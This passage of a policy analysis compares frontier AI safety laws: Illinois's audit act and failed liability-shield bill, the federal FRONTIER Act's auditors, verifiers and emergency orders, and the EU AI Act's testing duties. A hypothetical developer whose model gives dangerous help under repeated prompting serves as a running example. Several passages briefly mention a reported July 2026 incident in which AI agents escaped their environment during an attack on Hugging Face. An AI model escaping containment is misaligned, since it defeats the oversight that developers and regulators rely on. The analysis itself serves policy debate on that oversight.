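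The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York. The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers. A company that becomes one after 2027 has 90 days before the requirement takes effect.

Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, including registration and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

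The audit covers one section of the act. The auditor checks that the developer has published a framework covering the ten required topics, followed that framework, issued its transparency reports, sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and avoided materially misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them directly. The omission of incident reporting is odd, because the act accepts a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

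### Who may be an auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting to the developer could serve as its auditor. A developer may also replace an auditor whose report it disliked, a weakness familiar from research on who should pay auditors.

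The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, did not require auditors to be competent or independent. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in it would stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the audit, according to CNHI. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, added the rules on financial interests and required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Curran later became a co-sponsor, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

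The new wording probably rules out the neighbor, but it does not require the auditor to assign a technical expert to the audit. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required every audit to involve at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in model safety.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Tight restrictions would be hard to reconcile with ordinary auditing standards, which require auditors to document their evidence. The act also gives access only to "materials", so it does not clearly entitle an auditor to test a model or interview the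 people who tested it.

### What happens to the report

The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it, "certifying the results of the audit". The May 11 version would have required the auditor to report every instance of noncompliance it identified, however minor.

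Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer may redact only what it needs to in order to protect, for example, trade secrets, security or public safety. It may not redact material because it is embarrassing, but it makes the redactions after the auditor has finished.

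Officials may have trouble checking the audit reports because the final act lets a developer keep its usual redactions even in the copy it shows them. The May 11 version would have let officials request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The Attorney General might still obtain the full text by subpoena, and the act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests.

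Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which have the same $1 million and $3 million limits as New York's. They apply to a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, among other violations. An unfavorable audit report brings no automatic penalty and does not stop a release, but it could help the Attorney General identify a breach of the framework. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

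### How a weak framework passes

Latham & Watkins calls the Illinois requirement a compliance audit, and the wording supports that reading. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section requires only that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. One topic is the review of the "adequacy of mitigations", which the developer does itself.

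Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, is now a large developer, and its lawyers rewrite its framework to promise as little as possible. Under the new framework, one employee will spend an afternoon trying to get dangerous help from each new model, and the head of product will read the results before deciding whether to release it. Larkfield will treat a model as too dangerous only if it gives complete instructions for a biological weapon on the first request. The company will use outside testers "where appropriate".

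The employee holds 20 conversations. The model gives dangerous help in 9 of them, though never on the first request. The head of product reads the results and releases the model, and Larkfield publishes a summary of the test. The auditor finds a sentence or two on each of the ten topics, a log of the afternoon's work, and proof that the head of product read the results in time, so Larkfield has substantially complied. The auditor's recommendations only have to cover compliance, so the report does not have to mention that the test was weak or the limit unreasonable.

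When reviewing internal controls, the auditor might note that the person responsible for launching the product also decides whether it is safe. If Larkfield's website claimed that the model posed no serious risk, the auditor would have to consider whether the 9 bad conversations made that claim misleading. Larkfield can avoid this problem by saying little about safety. Its transparency report might harm Larkfield more than the audit, because anyone could read there that the model failed in 9 of 20 conversations.

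The earlier Illinois bill would have made Larkfield's conduct illegal. It required a plan that "would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk" if the developer carried it out, and banned using or deploying a model that posed such a risk. But the auditor would have checked compliance with the plan and identified passages too vague to check, while the Attorney General would have had to prove that the plan was inadequate.

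CNHI reported that TechNet, a technology industry group, objected even to the amended version of SB 315 because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Auditors do need some judgment to decide whether compliance was "substantial", but the act does not require them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which is much harder. This makes the audit easier to carry out but a clean report less informative.

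### No official audit standards before 2028

The act does not let any state agency set audit standards, accredit auditors or reject a report. The Emergency Management Agency can design forms, collect fees and list federal laws that it accepts as equivalent. It could probably use the registration form to ask who a developer's auditor is, but it could not reject that auditor. Its first yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law, is due on January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that Illinois has no system for licensing or overseeing auditors, whereas a federal draft bill would create one and also have auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate.

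Auditors will have to rely on the act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as planning and evidence, but they do not help an auditor decide how many attacks a red team should try. There are hardly any established best practices for auditing safety frameworks, although an auditor could borrow the checklist method that Homewood and colleagues describe.

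California may supply more official auditing standards. Its state agency must finish the groundwork for a new law on AI auditors by December 1, 2027, a month before the Illinois duty begins. Illinois auditors don't have to use California's standards, but a developer would find it easier to defend an audit that met them. A court could also settle what counts as a proper audit if the Attorney General sued over a poor one.

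Congress could also fill the gap. Pritzker said before signing that Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. Developers could then comply with Illinois law by following the federal law, but only if the federal audit rules were at least roughly as strict.

In the Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the act describes "a profession that does not exist". They have a point about qualifications and standards, but an accounting firm with some technical staff could check Larkfield's logs and signatures today. The shortage of qualified people would matter much more if the auditor had to decide whether Larkfield's safeguards were good enough.

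### SB 3444: protection from lawsuits

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. OpenAI backed the bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person.

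People harmed by a company's failure to take reasonable care can normally sue it for negligence. SB 3444 would have blocked such claims for the worst disasters. Suppose an attacker uses Larkfield's model to make a pathogen that kills 150 people. To win, the victims' families would have to prove something closer to Larkfield knowing of a serious danger and ignoring it. Showing that a careful developer would have limited repeated attempts would not be enough. If the attack had instead killed 90 people and injured nobody else, the families could still have sued for negligence, so the bill would have protected a developer more after the larger disaster.

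The developer would have posted its protocol on its website rather than filing it with the state, and no auditor or official would have had to review it. The developer needed to include only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests and safeguards, and could state that no outsiders took part. PPC Land notes that a developer could skip these requirements if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" rules would also have counted, so a company that already followed California's SB 53 might have gained the protection without extra safety work.

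A developer with a similar protocol could qualify another way, by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act or by signing an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. A developer that chose the federal agreement had to certify to the Attorney General that the agreement met the bill's conditions, which was the bill's only certification requirement. The models did not have to pass any of the agency's tests. A false certificate would have violated the bill, but the bill set no penalty for violations.

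There is a reasonable case for giving certified developers some protection from liability. It gives them a reason to publish their tests and admit government evaluators without a regulator forcing them to. Developers also cannot foresee every misuse of a model, and the threat of enormous damages might make insurance unaffordable or keep useful models off the market. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified that states should avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Kyrylenko (2026). Her argument supports uniform rules, but an Illinois liability shield would have added another difference between states.

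The case against SB 3444 is stronger. The threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to take precautions that no statute lists, and the bill would have weakened that threat for a company that followed a document it wrote itself. The bill would also have made careful testing legally risky, because a thorough test that found a danger could later be used as evidence of recklessness, while a weak test that found nothing would leave less evidence. Under ordinary negligence law, by contrast, failing to test properly can itself count against a company. Reduced liability would be easier to justify if an independent assessor first had to find the company's safeguards adequate.

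Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). Several policy experts told Wired that the bill went further than those OpenAI had supported (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued against reducing AI companies' liability and said the bill had a slim chance of passing.

SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, a day after passing SB 315 by 52 votes to 5. The House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 the following week. By then Cunningham was one of SB 315's co-sponsors, and OpenAI also backed it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI now sees the three states' laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach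 it calls "reverse federalism". SB 3444 could in theory return before the legislature's term ends in January 2027, as SB 315 did after more than a year in the same committee.

SB 315 offers no comparable protection. It does not let private citizens sue over violations of the act, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged, so an audited developer can still face a negligence claim. A clean audit report might help the developer show that it took reasonable care, while a published list of deviations would help plaintiffs.

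## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would extend yearly compliance audits like those in Illinois to the whole country and make the very largest developers hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under the July text, an assessor could find a developer's safeguards inadequate, but no official would clearly have the power to make the developer improve them unless a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan published revisions in November that address this gap.

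### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into tiers by training compute, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The figures in the table come from the version pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, and revenue and spending are measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added | Outside check |
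|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially changed model; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yearly compliance audit |
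| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give an independent verification organization (IVO) access and respond to its recommendations | Adequacy assessment at least every six months |

The spending test covers a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells little, which the state laws do not, but it misses some companies that the states cover. For example, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI would be a large developer in California. Its spending over three years would total $900 million, just under the $1 billion threshold, so it would be in the lowest federal tier.

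The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when setting them. Those improvements will usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

The bill is stricter about incidents than the state laws are. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning that its agents had escaped, if the models involved passed the compute threshold. The bill is weaker on false or misleading statements by developers, which it penalizes only in three kinds of document that it requires: transparency reports, registration statements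 and the reports that very large developers file after an assessment. California's SB 53 also covers what a company says elsewhere about catastrophic risk.

### A compliance audit and an adequacy assessment

The compliance audit provision takes much of its wording from the Illinois law, including the ban on fees that depend on the result. Each year, a large developer would choose an auditor to determine whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, which the Illinois law does not clearly provide. But auditors would not need a license, and they would not have to judge whether the framework was adequate.

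An IVO would assess a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only in-house. It would have to decide whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk".

Some weighing of this kind is unavoidable, because a fixed limit on risk could block a model that also prevents many deaths. But the bill compares total benefits with total risk, which can excuse poor safeguards. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose that limiting repeated attempts, at a cost of $5 million, would halve the chance of catastrophe. The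 limit would save an expected $5 billion, a thousand times its cost, but the model passes without it. The IVO could not formally recommend the limit, since its report covers only the corrections "necessary" to reach the acceptable level. A court hearing a negligence case would be more likely to ask why the company had skipped such a cheap precaution.

An IVO might therefore pass Larkfield AI, the invented company whose model gives dangerous help in 7% of attempts, if the IVO valued the model's benefits highly enough. The test also allows more danger from a commercially successful model, even though the customers who benefit may not be the people at risk. The bill does not specify how to value a death, or whether the developer's profits count as a benefit. Until someone settles these questions, two IVOs cannot be expected to reach the same answer about the same model.

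### The rules due within 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to address every topic the bill lists, such as risk thresholds, outside testing, protection against theft and the decision to release a model. These requirements could be much more specific than the bill, which requires only "information relating to how" a developer handles each topic. For example, the Under Secretary might require a minimum number of adversarial conversations, or tests of every tool that customers can connect to the model.

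Another set would cover the licensing and supervision of IVOs, including conflicts of interest, funding disclosure, and minimum requirements for assessments. In it, officials could limit the differences between IVOs by prescribing a common method for weighing benefits against risk.

The remaining rules would define a "substantial modification" of a model and a "material modification" of a framework. Under the bill, substantial modifications could include releasing a model's weights, allowing customers to fine-tune it or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Connecting Larkfield's chatbot to a web browser might qualify, and Larkfield would then have to publish a new transparency report. Because developers change their products constantly, a very strict definition would produce more reports than anyone had time to read, but a loose one would let important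 changes through without a report.

All this work would fall to an office that does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The criticism is fair, because the bill has no budget for writing rules or licensing assessors, and the registration fees it authorizes may cover only the cost of registration. The sponsors' June draft had given the licensing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

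### How an IVO gets, keeps and loses a license

An applicant for a license would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers had made them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find the whole plan adequate, and the applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions. An IVO could hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for their work.

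The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on any of these findings:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- The IVO lost its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- It had failed to meet its other obligations under the bill.

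Even after a finding about inadequate models, an IVO could keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report problems, though it might also list every conceivable weakness to protect itself. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, praised the prospect of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes."

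The accountability Freedman describes would come almost entirely from the license, because the bill gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, not property loss, and only if its "willful misconduct" caused the harm. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

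The case for some immunity is strong. A small assessor could not pay for a disaster costing billions and probably could not buy insurance against one, so without protection few organizations would want the job. But the bill also protects careless IVOs. A cap on damages would have addressed the insurance problem while still making negligent IVOs pay something. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its fines for violating the assessment rules apply only to developers. Developers do not share the immunity, so victims could still sue a company like Larkfield for negligence.

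### One assessment by the calendar

Suppose Larkfield has become a very large developer and its IVO delivers a report on March 1. The IVO concludes that a persistent user is too likely to get dangerous help, and that this risk outweighs the model's benefits. It recommends limiting repeated attempts and running a new round of tests with the web browser connected. Larkfield and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so once the IVO has submitted it, Larkfield cannot negotiate over a draft that officials never see.

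By March 15, day 14, Larkfield must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. Larkfield replies that it will start designing a limit on repeated attempts and will run the browser tests in the autumn. The IVO has seven days to respond. On March 22, day 21, it sends Larkfield a signed opinion that these steps are not enough.

By March 31, day 30, Larkfield must file a report with the Under Secretary that contains its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it must publish a summary of the assessment and a redacted copy. The bill does not require it to publish the March 22 opinion, so the public would learn that the IVO had found a problem but might not learn that it had rejected Larkfield's solution. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from public records requests.

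Larkfield has now met every deadline, and its model has been on sale throughout. The next full report may not arrive for another five months. The IVO must report sooner if new information undermines an earlier finding, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether Larkfield has carried out the recommendations.

The first assessment could be a long way off. These are the latest dates if the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and licensing the first IVO took six months. The six months is a guess, because the bill sets no deadline for licensing.

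| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary issues the licensing rules | 180 days | Late December 2027 |
| Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on work | No limit; six months assumed | Late June 2028 |
| Very large developers hire an IVO | One year | Late June 2029 |
| IVO submits its first report | Six months | Late December 2029 |
| Developer publishes a redacted copy | 30 days | Late January 2030 |

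Even without the assumed six months, the deadlines add up to about two years before the first report. A developer could hire an IVO sooner, and the IVO could report sooner, but late rules would delay both. The compliance audit would start earlier, because large developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of enactment.

### Recommendations that a developer can decline

The July text does not clearly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. Larkfield must describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take to implement" them. It can be fined up to $1 million a day if it fails to reply or materially misrepresents its plans in its report to the Under Secretary, but the bill sets no fine for replying honestly and promising too little.

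Some of the bill's text supports the opposite reading. It refers to "corrective action obligations", which suggests that its drafters thought they had created some. It also requires the Under Secretary to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and probably concerns an IVO's own failings. Even if the Under Secretary used it to order Larkfield to act, disobeying such a rule is not on the list of violations that carry a fine.

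A bad report would still hurt Larkfield. Victims of a later disaster could use it as evidence that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate, and customers and insurers could read the published version. If Larkfield added the recommended limit to its framework, the limit would become binding, because breaking the framework carries a fine of up to $1 million a day. The July text puts considerable pressure on a developer to improve but lets the developer decide whether to do so.

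The minimum rules for frameworks have a similar gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* says that a developer's framework would have to conform to them. But the section of the bill that requires a framework lists the topics it must cover and doesn't mention conformity with the minimum rules. The fines apply to violations of "this section", while the power to make the rules is in a different one. A court might decide that Congress could not have meant the rules to be optional, but courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly. Adding one phrase would fix this, so the gap looks more like a drafting error than a concession to industry.

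The developer would also choose its own IVO. Licensing would exclude the worst candidates, and the Under Secretary could write strict conflict-of-interest rules, but a developer could still look for the licensed IVO with the most lenient methods. Only a handful of companies are likely to reach the top tier, so losing one client could ruin an IVO. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, yet they would presumably depend on that industry's fees. It does not repeat for IVOs the ban on fees that depend on the result. It would, however, have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether the IVO market is competitive and independent.

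Jim Germer raises a related objection in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in Accounting Today. Germer (2026) calls the bill "a meaningful step forward" but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep the materials supporting each assessment for five years. That is less useful if the developer never recorded how it made a decision, because an assessor would then have to reconstruct it from people's memories.

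### Emergency orders

Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be total or limited to certain customers and uses, and it could allow the model to stay in service if the developer added specified safeguards. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

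The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that there is no time. If Larkfield receives such an order on May 1, it has until May 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, so by June 10 at the latest. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but also appoints any hearing officer and makes the decision.

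The provisional order expires after 45 days, on June 15. To keep Larkfield's restrictions in place, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings by then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding based on current facts. A company that breaks an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

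Larkfield could not normally challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, although it could bring a constitutional challenge earlier. It could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Larkfield might therefore lose up to 45 days of sales to a mistaken order before a judge could look at the evidence. That delay is easy to defend when a model is helping someone build a weapon, but much harder to defend if the Secretary has acted for political reasons.

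The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Read literally, the definition covers any model that poses such a risk today, even if a disaster is years away. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add something, and a court might agree. The Secretary also need not weigh the model's benefits, so an order could stop a model that an IVO had found acceptable.

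The bill would also limit the executive branch by making its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The provision responds to worries raised by the administration's informal restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. It would not stop officials from restricting a model on other grounds, such as export control.

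### What happens to state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. However, California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new." The bill would also block future state requirements for outside testing, including the independent tests that Governor Newsom recommended in November.

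States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws. State attorneys general could also enforce most of the federal duties after opting in to receive reports. A lawsuit by the U.S. Attorney General over the same violations would take priority.

A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. States might therefore lose the power to require a transparency report but keep the power to pass the strictest kind of law. Developers would certainly argue in court that such a ban conflicted with the federal system.

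Preemption would also start before the federal requirements did. The bill sets no separate start date for it, so states would lose these powers at enactment. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and the very largest would probably have more than two years before their first IVO report. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would be a simple improvement, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

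The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies a different danger, that the federal system "might not survive review" after it has displaced the state laws. The bill does not specify what happens to preemption if a court strikes down another part. Courts often keep the rest of a statute in such cases, so the states could lose their laws without gaining a working federal system.

### From the June draft to the November revisions

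The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered AI education, layoffs, cybersecurity and research funding. Under the draft, a licensed IVO would have carried out a single "audit and assessment" of every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July bill splits this into two checks and reserves the harder one for a much smaller group. A company with $2 billion in revenue, for example, would have had its safeguards judged under the draft but not under the July bill.

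The draft's preemption was broader than the July bill's but temporary. It would have displaced state laws that specifically targeted AI model development and would have expired after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, as well as part of a law on watermarking, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Both would probably survive the July bill, because they have little to do with catastrophic risk. But the July preemption has no end date, so states could not wait for it to expire if the federal system worked badly.

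The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protection, which would have entitled workers who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and twice their lost pay. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this omission odd, because the July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the bill wouldn't protect them if the company found out and fired them. The omission also matters for the assessments, because employees are often best placed to tell an IVO that it has been shown only part of a test.

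On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions would guarantee evaluators access, have the government assign them to developers, allow corrective orders, and preserve state laws stronger than the federal one.

Government assignment would best protect IVOs' independence, because a strict IVO would no longer risk losing clients to more lenient IVOs. It would also give officials more influence over the result, and an administration hostile to one company could assign it a demanding IVO while giving its competitor a lenient one. Assigning IVOs by lot or rotation would reduce that risk.

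A corrective order would close the gap in the Larkfield example. After the IVO rejected Larkfield's plan on March 22, an official could order the limit on repeated attempts without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The effect would depend on details such as the deadline for obeying the order, the fine for ignoring it, and whether the developer could keep selling the model during an appeal.

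Keeping stronger state laws would make the federal act a minimum standard. Someone would have to decide which laws are stronger, which will not always be easy. For example, New York's law requires more detail in a framework than the July bill does but defines an incident more narrowly. Comparing the laws duty by duty would preserve more state law than comparing whole statutes.

### Supporters, critics and the new Congress

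Many AI safety groups welcomed the July bill while asking for changes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked that it concentrated on a few companies and left the rest of the industry alone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found it "meaningfully better" than the June draft, but said important issues remained. Trahan's office collected these comments, so they lean toward praise. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

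Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less supportive. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the preemption of state safeguards and the lack of protection for whistleblowers. ARI's complaint that whistleblowers have no "avenue" to report violations is slightly too strong, because there is a confidential channel for reporting incidents. But that channel does not cover other violations, such as a developer ignoring its own framework.

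The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, but neither had acted on it by September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had pushed for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the attack on Hugging Face he also wanted to add language on containing models. This would have filled a gap in the July text, which covers internal use but sets no specific rules for keeping an experimental model inside its test environment. In mid-September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

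If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take over the majority, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new term (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

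The change of majority helps Trahan's version more than the July text. But a bill still needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the White House dislikes strict state laws. Preemption is probably the July bill's main appeal to Republicans and to companies that want one national rule. If Trahan lets stronger state laws stand, she loses much of that appeal and may have to accept a weaker form of government assignment or corrective orders to regain their support. Congress will also have to choose between private verifiers and rival plans for the government to test models itself.

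## The European Union: adversarial testing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to attack their own models in tests and to reduce the serious risks they find. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them by testing models itself, ordering developers to restrict or withdraw models, and imposing fines. Developers do not need approval to release a model. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explain their decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the Commission can overrule them afterwards.

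### Which models the act covers

In the AI Act, a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51*, published online by the European Commission, presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

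The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Under the Commission's guidelines, the argument should be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, wasted much of its computing power on a badly designed training run, it might succeed by showing that its model performs far below the leading ones. Good safeguards would probably not be enough, because they do not change the model's underlying abilities.

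The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons. This power addresses Governor Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models better than anything in the California law he signed.

The presumption may soon cover too many models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking about 18 models above 10^25 operations, three of them above 10^26. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission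 to raise the threshold, add measures of ability, or create a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the act dated July 27, 2026.

It is less clear whether the act covers models that a company never releases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or development before they reach the market, yet developers must also address systemic risks that arise from development. Together, these provisions suggest that the act covers a future product while the company is still building it, but may not cover a permanent research model. OpenAI could therefore argue that the EU's testing duties did not apply to the unreleased model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. California and New York cover such models more directly by requiring reports on internal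 use.

### The duty to test and reduce risk

*Article 55*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models and the computers they run on from attack.

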